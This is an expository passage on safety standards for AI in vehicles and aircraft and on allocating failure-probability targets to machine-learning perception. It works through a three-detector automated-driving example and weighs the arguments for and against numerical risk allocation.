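ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it provides information but doesn't impose requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. In the last case, engineers can avoid the allocation problem if a simple mechanical limit prevents the dangerous action, because they can assign the failure target to the limit instead of the neural network. This doesn't work when the hazard is a missed pedestrian, because no simple device can recognise one. The successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

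UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Braband and Schäbe say the 2019 draft covers what developers must argue but not how to argue it. They quote its warning that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that the system works reliably within its declared operating conditions, for controls on data quality, and for "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". That assessment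 uses the same probability limits as the FAA's.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard for development and certification, so it follows the tradition of development rigour. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE planned supporting documents for mid-2027.

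### From a vehicle's target to its detectors

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) proposed writing safety requirements for perception in terms of its uncertainty. They distinguish reducing this uncertainty to an acceptable level from reducing the vehicle's risk, so an argument is needed to connect the two. Salay and colleagues later provided a template for that argument and demonstrated it in a detailed case study. The template links safety requirements for the whole vehicle to performance requirements for its perception components.

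Werling and colleagues also model what the sensors have in common. For the partly blocked lane, the permitted failure probability of one in two million is too low to test directly, so they use three channels based on radar, camera and laser. The car makes an emergency stop if two of them signal for one. The developers train the channels on separate datasets to reduce simultaneous failures.

The engineers measure the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle instead of giving the channel a fixed pass-or-fail miss rate, because a late detection may still slow the car enough to prevent an injury. They run experiments on a test track to find what affects this distance. In an example with simulated data, they vary the obstacle's position and angle, the car's speed and the rain. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 runs and misses the effect of the angle. Testing all 16 combinations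 six times each takes 96 runs and finds that effect, along with an interaction between angle and speed.

The measured relationships go into a *Bayesian network*, a model that records which quantities directly influence which others. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters drawn from the network give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 such injuries per million hours, about seven times the rate for human drivers in all situations combined.

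The simulation also shows why. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the obstacle later, and the car needs more distance to stop. Speed is thus a common cause that multiplying three separate miss rates would have left out. Since the obstacle usually comes from a congested neighbouring lane, the engineers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it, and set that limit so that the risk falls within the budget. They could lower the system's maximum speed instead, but that would make the system much less useful.

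### The dispute over numerical allocation

Supporters of numerical allocation can point to this example, where the first design looked reasonable, with three different sensors and a majority vote, but the calculation showed that it was not good enough. Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. A sensitivity analysis can identify an assumption that heavily affects the result, so that engineers can collect more data on it. A reviewer who sees 0.01 · 0.01 · 0.01 in a fault tree also knows to ask for evidence of independence, whereas a list of completed development activities has no equivalent step to question.

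The objection is that a learned component's errors are systematic, so a single rate gives a false impression of precision. The 1% miss rate in the fog example is a weighted average of 19% in fog and 0.05% in other weather, so it fits neither condition and would be higher in a foggier region. A margin of error can also understate the uncertainty. Werling and colleagues' result of 5.6 in 100,000 has a margin of 1.1, which covers only the simulation's randomness. If the network omits an important influence, the true risk could be far outside that margin.

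Hardware failure rates have some of the same weaknesses as learned components' error rates. The FAA says component failure data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so it sets its limits only as orders of magnitude. It also warns that meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. A learned component's dependence on its environment is therefore a reason to use its numbers carefully, but not by itself a reason to avoid assigning it any.

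Aviation practice also partly helps with misleading averages. When an aircraft is meant to land in very poor visibility, the FAA says designers should usually set the probability of that condition to 1, however rare it is. Under this rule, the car with three detectors would have to meet its target when foggy driving is considered by itself. In fog, 0.19³ of obstacles, or about 0.7%, are missed by all three detectors, which is nearly 7,000 times the limit. The engineers would have to improve the detectors or stop the system from operating in fog. BMW's illustrative traffic-jam system similarly hands control back to the driver when it rains. This approach helps only with conditions that someone has identified and the car can recognise.

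Failing an allocation is stronger evidence about a design than passing it. If a redundant design exceeds its budget in a simple calculation that assumes independence, shared causes will usually make the true failure rate even higher. But a pass depends on shared misses being rare enough, and testing that directly would take as many obstacles as testing a single detector to the same limit. Developers who test only a few hundred obstacles per detector must support the rest of the claim with engineering arguments, such as that the detectors use different kinds of sensors and were trained on separate data. The number in the fault tree is then only as reliable as these qualitative arguments.
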